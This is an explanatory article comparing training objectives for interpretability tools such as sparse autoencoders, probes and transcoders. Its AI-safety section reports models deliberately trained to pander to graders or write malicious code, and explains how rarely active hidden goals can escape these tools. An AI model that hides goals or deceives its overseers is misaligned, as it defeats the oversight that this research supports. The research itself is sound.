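# Training interpretability tools on causal effects instead of reconstruction

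## What an interpretability tool is trained to do

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The networks discussed here are mostly language models, which take a piece of text and return a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. A model's engineers can inspect each number it computes, but thousands of raw numbers mean little to a person. Researchers therefore build tools that turn the numbers into something readable, such as a list of concepts, a yes-or-no answer, or an English sentence.

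Most of these tools are trained with machine learning, so researchers have to choose a training goal. Many train a tool to reconstruct the network's internal numbers from a few readable components. Others train it on how those numbers affect the network's behaviour. The choice affects which parts of the network the tool shows.

### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the standard design for a language model, passes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this vector encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, and at the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into scores for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and position.

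Researchers usually suppose that a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the text such as being in French, as a direction in the space of activations. If these directions all had to be at right angles to each other, a network with a few thousand dimensions could hold only a few thousand features, which seems far too few. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks hold more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this on small networks that compress a long list of features into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. A purely linear network can at best store the few strongest components, but one with a slight nonlinearity can store more features than it has dimensions when few are active at once.

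Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example with five features in a plane. Their directions form a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart. When two neighbours are active at strength 1, reading off one of them gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But when there are more features than dimensions, nobody can read the features off the coordinates one at a time. The weights do not list the feature directions, so a tool has to find them.

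### The sparse autoencoder and the linear probe

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without anybody naming them in advance. Given an activation x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)  (the encoder)

x̂ = Dz + c  (the decoder)

The matrix E has many more rows than x has entries, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, which is either off or on with some strength. Each column of D is a direction, and the copy x̂ is a sum of the directions whose latents are on, plus a constant. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make the average of this loss small:

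‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ favors fewer active latents over a more accurate reconstruction.

Training could lower the penalty without changing anything else by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each latent in the penalty by the length of its direction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty. Its TopK version keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active latents (L0) directly and avoids shrinking the ones it keeps.

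Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to discussions of brain science. However, the loss does not reward this sort of readability. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that unreadable directions would satisfy it just as well. A person or another model names the latents afterwards by looking at the texts on which each is most active.

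To train a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects activations labeled for that property and fits a direction w and a threshold t so that w·x > t predicts the label of an activation x. In Levine's example, a probe on the last token's activation in "The keys on the table" predicts whether the subject is plural.

Probes take little compute, but they can read a property from an activation even when the network doesn't use that property. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from chess. Probes on an untrained network with random weights still scored 0.89 at predicting castling rights, because those rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the game record. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and observe the output.

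### Five training objectives

The tools compared here differ mainly in what their training rewards.

| Objective | What training rewards | Data it needs | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation (SAE) | A close copy from few latents | Recorded activations, no labels | What later layers do with the activation |
| Preserve the output (end-to-end SAE) | Unchanged predictions when the copy replaces the activation | Text, and the network itself to run on it | Anything that does not move the output on that text |
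| Produce a chosen effect (distributed alignment search) | The output change that a stated hypothesis predicts after a swap | Pairs of inputs, a hypothesis and the expected outputs | Whatever the hypothesis leaves out |
| Predict behaviour (predictive concept decoder, some tools that answer in text) | Correct predictions of what the network does | Activations paired with records of behaviour | Whether the basis for the prediction is also a cause |
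| Match labels (linear probe) | Correct labels for one property | Activations with labels | Every other property, and whether the network uses this one |

For the output objective, "unchanged" usually means a small KL divergence between the network's predictions before the replacement, p, and after it, q. The KL divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

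Data requirements partly explain why most tools are trained to copy activations. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that engineers can record activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for many SAEs. To train an SAE to preserve the network's output, they must run the network twice at every step, with and without the copy, and then trace the error back through the network. This roughly quadruples the compute. Labels and paired inputs take human effort to produce, and they limit the tool to questions that somebody has already thought of.

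### A worked example

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, each with mean zero. The large one has variance 9 and the small one has variance 1. The network's output is 4 times the small number, so the output has variance 16. A tool can keep only one direction and must replace the rest with its average, which is zero.

Suppose a tool can keep only one of two parts of an activation. The large part holds 90% of the variance but has no effect on the output, while the small part holds the other 10% and determines the whole output. Training on reconstruction makes the tool keep the large part, and training on the output makes it keep the small part. Engineers can also add the two losses together, weighting the output error by α. The total loss is then 1 + 16α if the tool keeps the large part and 9 if it keeps the small part, so the tool switches to the small part when α rises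 above ½.

Now add a rare kind of prompt, one in a hundred, on which the output is 4 times the large part.

| The tool keeps | Error in the activation | Output error, ordinary prompts | Output error, rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large part | 1 of 10 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 144 |
| The small part | 9 of 10 | 0 of 16 | 144 of 144 |

The output objective still favors keeping the small part, which gives an average error of 1.44, against 15.84 for the other part. This would remain true until the rare prompts made up a tenth of the training text. The resulting tool scores about 92% on the output objective but recovers nothing on the rare prompts. The reconstruction tool gets the rare prompts exactly right and the other 99% entirely wrong.

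The tool can do worse than leave out the large part. If the training text contains no rare prompts, the output loss doesn't constrain what the tool writes in place of that part. Suppose the tool can write something other than zero there, and after training it happens to write 5 times the small part. The training loss is still perfect, but the error on a rare prompt rises from 144 to 544.

Reconstruction preserved the rarely used part only because that part was large, so this example is not quite an argument for reconstruction. If the rare prompts had depended on a third part with variance ½, neither tool would have kept it.

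Training on interventions finds the small part, provided the hypothesis is about the output, because swapping the small part between two ordinary runs changes the output and swapping the large part does not. A probe trained on labels for the large part will find the large part, whether or not the model uses it.

In real networks, too, the size of a change to the activations is a poor guide to its effect. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random perturbations to activations in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Depending on their direction, perturbations of the same size could differ by as much as a factor of 1,000 in how much they worsened the model's predictions. Reconstruction loss, however, counts all errors of the same size equally.

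The *Global Workspace* report found proportions close to the example's. The researchers looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce a particular word. They then split the vector for a concept into a remainder and a component built from up to 16 of these directions. The component held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. In one type of trial, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then swapped in another sport. The new sport reached the top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped along the component, and in 5% when they swapped along the remainder. They scaled every perturbation to the same size, so this difference came from the direction of the swap.

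Some of that advantage arises because the researchers selected the directions for their effect on words. The model can still write fluently with these components suppressed, so the rest of the activation also contributes. Which part matters depends on the behaviour being measured.

### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers often call a tool faithful without saying what it is faithful to. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites the usual informal definition, that a faithful explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. This definition is hard to test as it stands, and it helps to separate three meanings of the word.

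A tool is faithful to the activation if its copy is close to the original. It is faithful to the output if the network behaves the same when the copy replaces the original, or if the tool correctly predicts what the network will do. It is faithful to the computation if the steps it describes are the ones the network takes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes the last two as behavioural and explanatory faithfulness.

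The worked example shows the difference between matching the activation and matching the output. A small change to it shows the difference between matching the output and matching the computation. Suppose the activation also contains a duplicate, a number that equals the small part on every training prompt but that the network never reads. A tool could read the duplicate and write its value where the small part belongs. It would then produce the right output on every training prompt but give a wrong account of where that output comes from. An intervention that changes only the duplicate would expose the mistake, because the tool's account predicts a new output while the network's output stays the same.

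Shi and colleagues set out a scale of six claims about a feature. The fourth is that the network's behaviour is preserved. The sixth, mechanistic faithfulness, requires an account to predict how changes it was not fitted to will affect both the network's internals and its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts an intervention as valid only if the model's training covered the altered states it creates.

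Even a narrower meaning of faithfulness can be measured in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that mark some of the input as important. One common measure keeps only the marked words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another deletes the marked words and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. An explanation that marks only "superb" passes the first check but fails the second, because "excellent" is still there after "superb" is deleted. The paper proves that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a claim of faithfulness is not very informative unless it names the measure.

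### The training objective and the test

A training objective is the number that training reduces, and a test is a measurement made afterwards to judge the tool. For standard SAEs, the two differ. Karvonen describes how engineers train SAEs on squared error, then judge them mainly by the increase in cross-entropy, which is how much worse the network predicts text when the SAE's copy of an activation replaces the original. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output should do better on this test, but its good score is then weaker evidence of anything beyond that, because training targeted nearly the same number.

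An SAE can also have a low training loss without helping anyone understand the model. Gao and colleagues observe that a dictionary with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct any activation perfectly by storing an entry for each one. They therefore test their SAEs in several other ways. For example, they check whether some latent matches a known property such as sentiment, whether a simple description predicts when a latent fires, and whether deleting a latent changes only a few of the output scores.

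Artificial data allow a stricter check because the experimenter knows the true features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. In the same setting, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of the true directions. A fairly good reconstruction score therefore does not show that the features are right, though the percentages may not carry over to language models, where real features are probably less evenly scattered.

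In the most convincing tests on real networks, researchers intervene on the network. Šekrst and Geld describe one in which researchers asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their tool showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the tool's account had been wrong, the model could easily have kept answering "Austin".

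### Two uses in AI safety

AI safety researchers particularly want these tools to detect deception, such as a model asserting something it internally represents as false, and to find goals that a model pursues but does not disclose. Reading the model's output is not enough for either, because a good lie resembles an honest answer and a well-hidden goal may rarely affect the output.

Researchers who want to detect deception know which property they are looking for, so they can collect examples of honest and dishonest behaviour and train a probe on the labels. But it is hard to ensure that the probe detects the property the labels describe. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned against reading much into their existence. A model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without actually lying, so a latent that activates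 on a novel about a swindler is not evidence that the model is lying.

An auditor searching for a hidden goal does not know what to look for, and so has no labels. A useful tool has to surface things nobody asked about. The *Global Workspace* report gives two examples from models researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In a model trained to pander to the biases of the systems grading it, the tool produced the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick".

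Like the large part in the worked example, a goal that affects the output only on rare prompts has little effect on the output over ordinary text, but it may not be large. A tool trained on the output over ordinary text is penalized little for leaving the goal out, and a tool trained on reconstruction keeps it only if it accounts for enough of the variance.

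## The case for reconstruction and sparsity

The main argument for reconstruction starts from the problem that an auditor looking for a hidden goal does not know in advance what to test for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) points out that many earlier methods fit a network's internals to a hypothesis the researcher already holds, using data collected for that hypothesis. These methods help little when a network does something surprising through a mechanism nobody has thought of. An SAE can be trained without a hypothesis, using only activations from ordinary text.

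One dictionary can serve many purposes. Marks and colleagues used one set of SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to study grammar, repair a biased classifier, and examine thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found in a large body of text. Training the SAEs took a lot of computing, but it only had to be done once. As Karvonen notes, engineers can also store and reuse activations, and they may need less data than they usually collect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens preserved a model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million.

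Reconstruction also keeps information that doesn't affect the output on the training text, as long as the information takes up enough of the activation. This matters if the network uses that information on other prompts or after further training.

### Squared error as a stand-in for function

Reducing an SAE's squared error may also help preserve the network's predictions, even though squared error ignores what later layers do with an activation. Gao and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, KL divergence was related to squared error by a power law, so each halving of the error cut the divergence by a constant factor. Engineers who reduce the error by enlarging the dictionary can therefore expect the network's predictions to stay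 closer to the originals.

The relationship between reconstruction error and the effect on the model's predictions depends on how the error is reduced. It did not hold in some cases when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active latents after training. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs also disturbed the predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions.

The remaining damage can also be large. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

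Another result supports the argument from unknown questions more directly. Gao and colleagues took 61 labeled tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and measured how well the best single latent predicted the labels for each task. The scores improved throughout the training of an SAE on GPT-4 activations, although its training used no labels.

### Using latents to find causes

Researchers can train an SAE on reconstruction and still use it to study causes, by intervening on its latents afterwards. Marks and colleagues write each activation as

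x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the strength of latent i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE failed to copy. Since ε is included, the equation is exact. They then treat every latent, and every error term, as a node in the network's computation.

To find the nodes that matter, they take a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number m that measures the behaviour, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the network on the first prompt, set one node to its value from the second, and record the change in m. This change is the node's indirect effect. Doing this separately for every node would take far too many runs, so they estimate it from the gradient:

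effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the node's values on the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for all nodes at once. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They keep the nodes and connections with large effects, which form a sparse feature circuit.

For subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of the performance of Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. With single neurons as nodes, explaining half the performance took around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes respectively. This comparison favors the SAEs, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed. When the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance collapsed. So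 the circuits are small partly because they leave some of the computation in error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The classifier experiment is better evidence that the readable part is useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They then examined the 67 latents in the Pythia classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and deleted them. The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of biographies, where chance accuracy for gender is 50%.

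| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair used no gender labels and worked almost as well as training on balanced data. But the researchers had built the bias themselves, so they knew roughly what to expect when they read the latents. They gave up on applying the same procedure to neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

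### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how a layer produced it. This is a problem when analyzing a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that an SAE latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one latent to another through an MLP layer therefore gives either an enormous circuit or an account that mixes what holds for one prompt with what holds in general.

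A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input, passes it through sparse latents, and is trained to match the layer's output. The loss is still a squared error, but the target is what the layer computes rather than the input itself, so the transcoder can leave out anything in the input that doesn't affect the layer's output.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a linear shortcut from a transcoder's input to its output and called the result a skip transcoder. On Gemma-2-2B, skip transcoders increased cross-entropy by 0.53%, against 1.60% for SAEs. Their latents were also easier to describe. Given a written description of a latent, a language model scored 79.6% at identifying which texts activate it, against 75.8% for SAE latents.

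The two gains have different causes. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents, a plain transcoder improved the description score from 70.2% to 78.7%, but it increased cross-entropy by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE's 1.10%. Adding the shortcut reduced that increase to 0.73%. Transcoders are also less general than SAEs. Paulo and colleagues could not adapt tests of removing knowledge or concepts to them, because those tests require the latents to hold all the information at a position.

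Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) goes further with cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with these transcoders gives a "replacement model", whose steps researchers can trace on a given prompt. As with sparse feature circuits, the circuit-tracer software for this method includes error nodes and lets users change a latent to check its predicted effect.

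The extra freedom can make the account wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that these tools can represent a chain of steps as direct connections. Suppose a network computes B from A, and then its output from B. A cross-layer latent for A can write both B and the output directly. The reconstruction is still perfect and uses fewer latents, so a sparsity penalty favors it. But the account now shows no path from B to the output, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect a change to B to have no effect.

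### Splitting, absorption and error

When engineers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single one, which is called feature splitting. The list of features therefore depends on the dictionary's size as well as on the network.

A related fault, absorption, is worse for anyone using a latent as a detector. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an SAE has a latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion", and the general latent may stay off on "lion". Let g be the direction for "starts with L" and s the direction for whatever else is specific to "lion". A dictionary containing g and s needs two active latents to copy g + s, while a dictionary containing g and g + s needs only one. Both copies are exact, so the sparsity term favors the second dictionary, whose general latent stays off on "lion". A latent for lying could miss a common type of lie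 in the same way.

Even large dictionaries leave some of the activation unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear function of the activation to predict about half of this error vector and over 90% of its size. Larger SAEs mostly struggled on the same contexts as smaller ones. These results suggest that the error is systematic, which matters more than random noise would, and that a larger dictionary will not remove all of it.

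Critics also suspect that dictionaries describe the text more than the network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got latents with plausible descriptions. Those networks had learned nothing, so the patterns must have come from the text. The choice of training data matters even for a trained network. When Ghosh and colleagues picked training activations that were as far apart as possible, instead of picking them at random, the latents got better description scores in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well.

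### Recurring latents and causal effects

If SAE latents reflect the network's own structure, different training runs should find the same ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same reference latent, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents were recovered at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction became good much earlier, so a researcher who relied only on the loss would have stopped training long before the latents stabilized.

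They also prove that more data brings dictionaries closer to agreement if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. The usual loss does not guarantee the second condition.

Comparing directions alone is also a weak test, since two latents can point the same way but fire on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) therefore compared the effects of removing latents in image-processing networks. For each latent, Li found the closest match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, removed each of the two in turn, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original latent. Depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed.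 None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions.

Li also gives a formula for how much two latents differ in what they add to the layer itself:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between their directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.96, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the difference is 0.46, well above the limit of 0.25, although the directions are almost identical. Predictions from this formula were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

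Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reports a more extreme failure, in which a latent matches a true feature almost perfectly but never fires when the feature is present. Bal calls such latents causally inert. The experiment used a toy network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions, so the true directions are known. A well-trained SAE matched all 22 with a cosine of at least 0.90, and 2 of the matches were inert. A poorly trained one matched 18, of which 3 were inert. (The abstract's figure of 77% comes from an earlier run, and counts 17 of all 22 closest matches, including those that failed the 0.90 test.)

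These five cases are weaker evidence about SAEs than they seem. The toy network stores some pairs of features as opposite ends of one line, and Bal's score ignores the sign of the cosine. In all five cases, the latent pointed opposite to the feature it was matched with and fired for the other feature in the pair. Keeping the sign would have ruled out these matches. In a check on GPT-2 with a looser threshold, 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent and one of those seven latents was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often matching latents are inert.

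### Certifying a dictionary

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether an SAE preserves enough of a network's predictions to support a mathematical guarantee. They put the copy in place of the activation and bound the network's true loss by three terms:

network's loss ≤ loss with the copy + average change in loss + Δ × rate of unfamiliar latents

The copy may use only latents that were active on a separate calibration text. The last term covers inputs that need other latents. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Meta's Llama-3-8B. The bound also includes an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The bound is informative if it is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

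| Llama-3-8B layer | KL divergence | Same top token | Bound with unlimited test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 bits | 0.8% | 26.29 bits |
| 16 | 5.93 bits | 18.1% | 17.05 bits |
| 20 | 3.87 bits | 36.2% | 12.52 bits |
| 30 | 1.11 bits | 67.0% | 7.17 bits |

No amount of test data can certify any of the layers the researchers tested from 4 to 16. The failure at layer 16 is partly an artifact of the bound. The loss with the copy is 10.72 bits, which already includes most of the damage done by the copy, but the bound adds the average change of 5.45 bits on top. The failure at layer 4 is real, since the network almost never picks the same token. However, the researchers kept only the 64 strongest latents at each position, which may not be how each SAE was designed to run. The layer also made much less difference in GPT-2. A certificate covers only the predictions, so it would not show that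 any latent's label is accurate.

### Faults of the objective and faults of training

Defenders of reconstruction can reply that several of these failures come from poor optimization. The best evidence is a fix from Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) that doesn't change the loss. The paper looks at each latent's encoder direction e, which detects it, and its decoder direction d, which writes it. If an activation is exactly s·d, the encoder reads s(e·d), so it recovers the strength s only if e·d = 1. In ordinary SAEs, e·d is near 1 for many latents but near 0 for a substantial group. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also found two separate groups, using a similar measure.

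Aligned training forces the value to be 1. Training adjusts a free vector a, and the encoder uses

e = a + d(1 − a·d)/‖d‖²

Taking the dot product with d gives a·d + 1 − a·d = 1 for any a. In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the method gave better reconstructions at the same L0 and more similar dictionaries across seeds. It also cut the share of latents that never fire from about 20% to nearly zero in small dictionaries. Results for Gemma were mixed on an automated version of the biased-classifier test, where ordinary training did slightly better when L0 was about 110 or less.

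Every aligned SAE is also a possible ordinary SAE, so ordinary training could have produced these better copies. It did not, and at least some of the dead latents and the instability therefore come from how the SAEs are trained.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a different defense, that the unstable latents matter little. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Most latents recurred in almost all runs or almost none. Deleting the unstable ones harmed the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents differed between runs but covered much the same region of activation space. When the researchers built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often, the reconstructions were nearly as good as before.

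This defense is weaker for safety work. The unstable latents fired on only 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and the researchers averaged the harm from deleting them over ordinary text. A latent for a rarely used hidden goal would also look unimportant on that measure. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes another problem with deletion, which is that a network often holds the same information at several tokens and can recover what a researcher deletes at one of them. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a latent is unimportant, whichever side cites it.

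Better optimization will not fix absorption, because the dictionary that misses lions has the lower loss. The cross-layer shortcut also lowers the loss, so better optimization will not remove it either. Both faults come from the sparsity term, so researchers could address them by changing that term and keeping the reconstruction objective. But squared error itself does not measure causal effects, so even a perfectly trained SAE that has to leave something out will leave out what is smallest, regardless of its effects.

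## The case for preserving the model's output

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) propose that an SAE should leave out whatever matters least to the network's predictions, rather than whatever is smallest. They call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behavior on the training text.

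### End-to-end training

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but a different loss. At each training step, the network runs once normally and once with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the activation at one layer. The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions from the two runs, plus a sparsity penalty. Gradients pass back through the later layers to the SAE, but the network's weights stay frozen. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier trained a similar dictionary end to end, but had to train the network along with it to get good performance.

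Write a for the original activation at layer l, â for the SAE's copy and zᵢ for the latents. Braun and colleagues compare three losses:

Ordinary: ‖a − â‖² + φ Σ zᵢ

End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ zᵢ

End-to-end with later layers: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ zᵢ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²

Here φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty and L is the number of layers. For each layer between the SAE and the output, the last sum compares the original activation aₖ with the activation âₖ that results from the copy.

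The third loss trains the SAE to match later activations because even a frozen network can reach the right predictions through a different computation than it normally uses. The SAE's reconstruction might trigger a transformation in a later layer that the network never uses on ordinary text, or uses for something else. Matching later activations makes this less likely. The loss still ignores errors at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop information that later layers don't use. However, later activations also contain information that never affects the output, and the SAE has to preserve some of that too.

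### The GPT-2 experiment

Braun and colleagues tested the losses mainly on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents, 60 times the number of dimensions in the activation, and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. The table compares three SAEs that increase cross-entropy by similar amounts. The last column gives the average length of the copy relative to the original activation, leaving out the first token of each passage.

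| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Cross-entropy increase | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The ordinary SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the model's predictions equally well. With the same number of active latents (L0), both end-to-end versions increased cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times longer to train, but extra computing doesn't explain their advantage, because giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much text made no noticeable difference.

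The plain end-to-end SAE reproduced the activations of later layers much worse than the ordinary one, even though the final predictions were about as good. Part of the error arises because its copies are too short. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a short copy can still have nearly the right effect. But later layers add outputs of the usual size to the stream, which gives new information too much weight relative to old. Correcting for length reduced the error without changing the overall pattern. With the third loss, the errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE.

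The comparison across random seeds is more worrying for plain end-to-end training. Two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar directions, as did two SAEs trained to match later layers, but two plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Many dictionaries can evidently preserve the same output, so a researcher can't assume that any one of them lists the network's own features. Matching later layers seems to solve much of this problem with little loss of sparsity.

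The researchers measured interpretability by scoring how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from a written description, using about 200 latents per SAE. Ordinary SAEs and those that match later layers scored about the same at similar L0. At similar cross-entropy increases, the SAEs that match later layers scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. Their latents were also sparser in that comparison, which may be why they were easier to describe. These comparisons don't cover plain end-to-end SAEs.

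Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that they train on their own test, the cross-entropy increase. They answer that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the network's performance, so researchers should optimize for that directly. This is a reasonable defense of the goal, but it doesn't make the cross-entropy increase a better test. The description scores are more informative because no SAE was trained to improve them. The smaller number of latents in use is also some evidence for the method, although Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduces this number for every type of SAE.

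### Cheaper ways to use effects

One way to save compute is to train an SAE on reconstruction and finish with a short period of training on the output, as Karvonen did. The gradient SAEs of Olmo and colleagues keep squared error as the loss throughout and change only which latents are active. Instead of the k largest latents, as in TopK, a gradient SAE keeps the k with the highest value of

zᵢ (1 + β |dᵢ · ∇L|)

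where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and ∇L is the gradient of the network's prediction loss with respect to the activation. The product dᵢ · ∇L estimates how much the loss would change per unit of the latent. Latents that miss the cut get no update, so the SAE has to learn to rebuild the activation from directions that affect the predictions.

On GPT-2, with 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Its reconstructions were about as accurate as TopK's and preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly better. The difference was larger when the researchers added a latent's direction to the activation and measured the probability of the tokens it points toward. On average, this probability rose more than five times as much with the gradient SAE's latents as with TopK's. The most influential latents were about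 equally strong in both SAEs, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents with no effect. This test favors latents that directly promote particular tokens and could miss latents that work through later layers.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, added a causal term to the loss. They worked with small transformers trained on artificial languages whose grammar they knew exactly. In a language of arithmetic expressions, an ordinary SAE had a latent that was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Changing this latent did not change how many expressions the network wrote, as it should have if the network used the latent to keep count. When a prompt needed four more expressions, the network wrote four, whatever value the researchers gave the latent. Changing a latent for adjectives in a simplified version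 of English also had essentially no effect.

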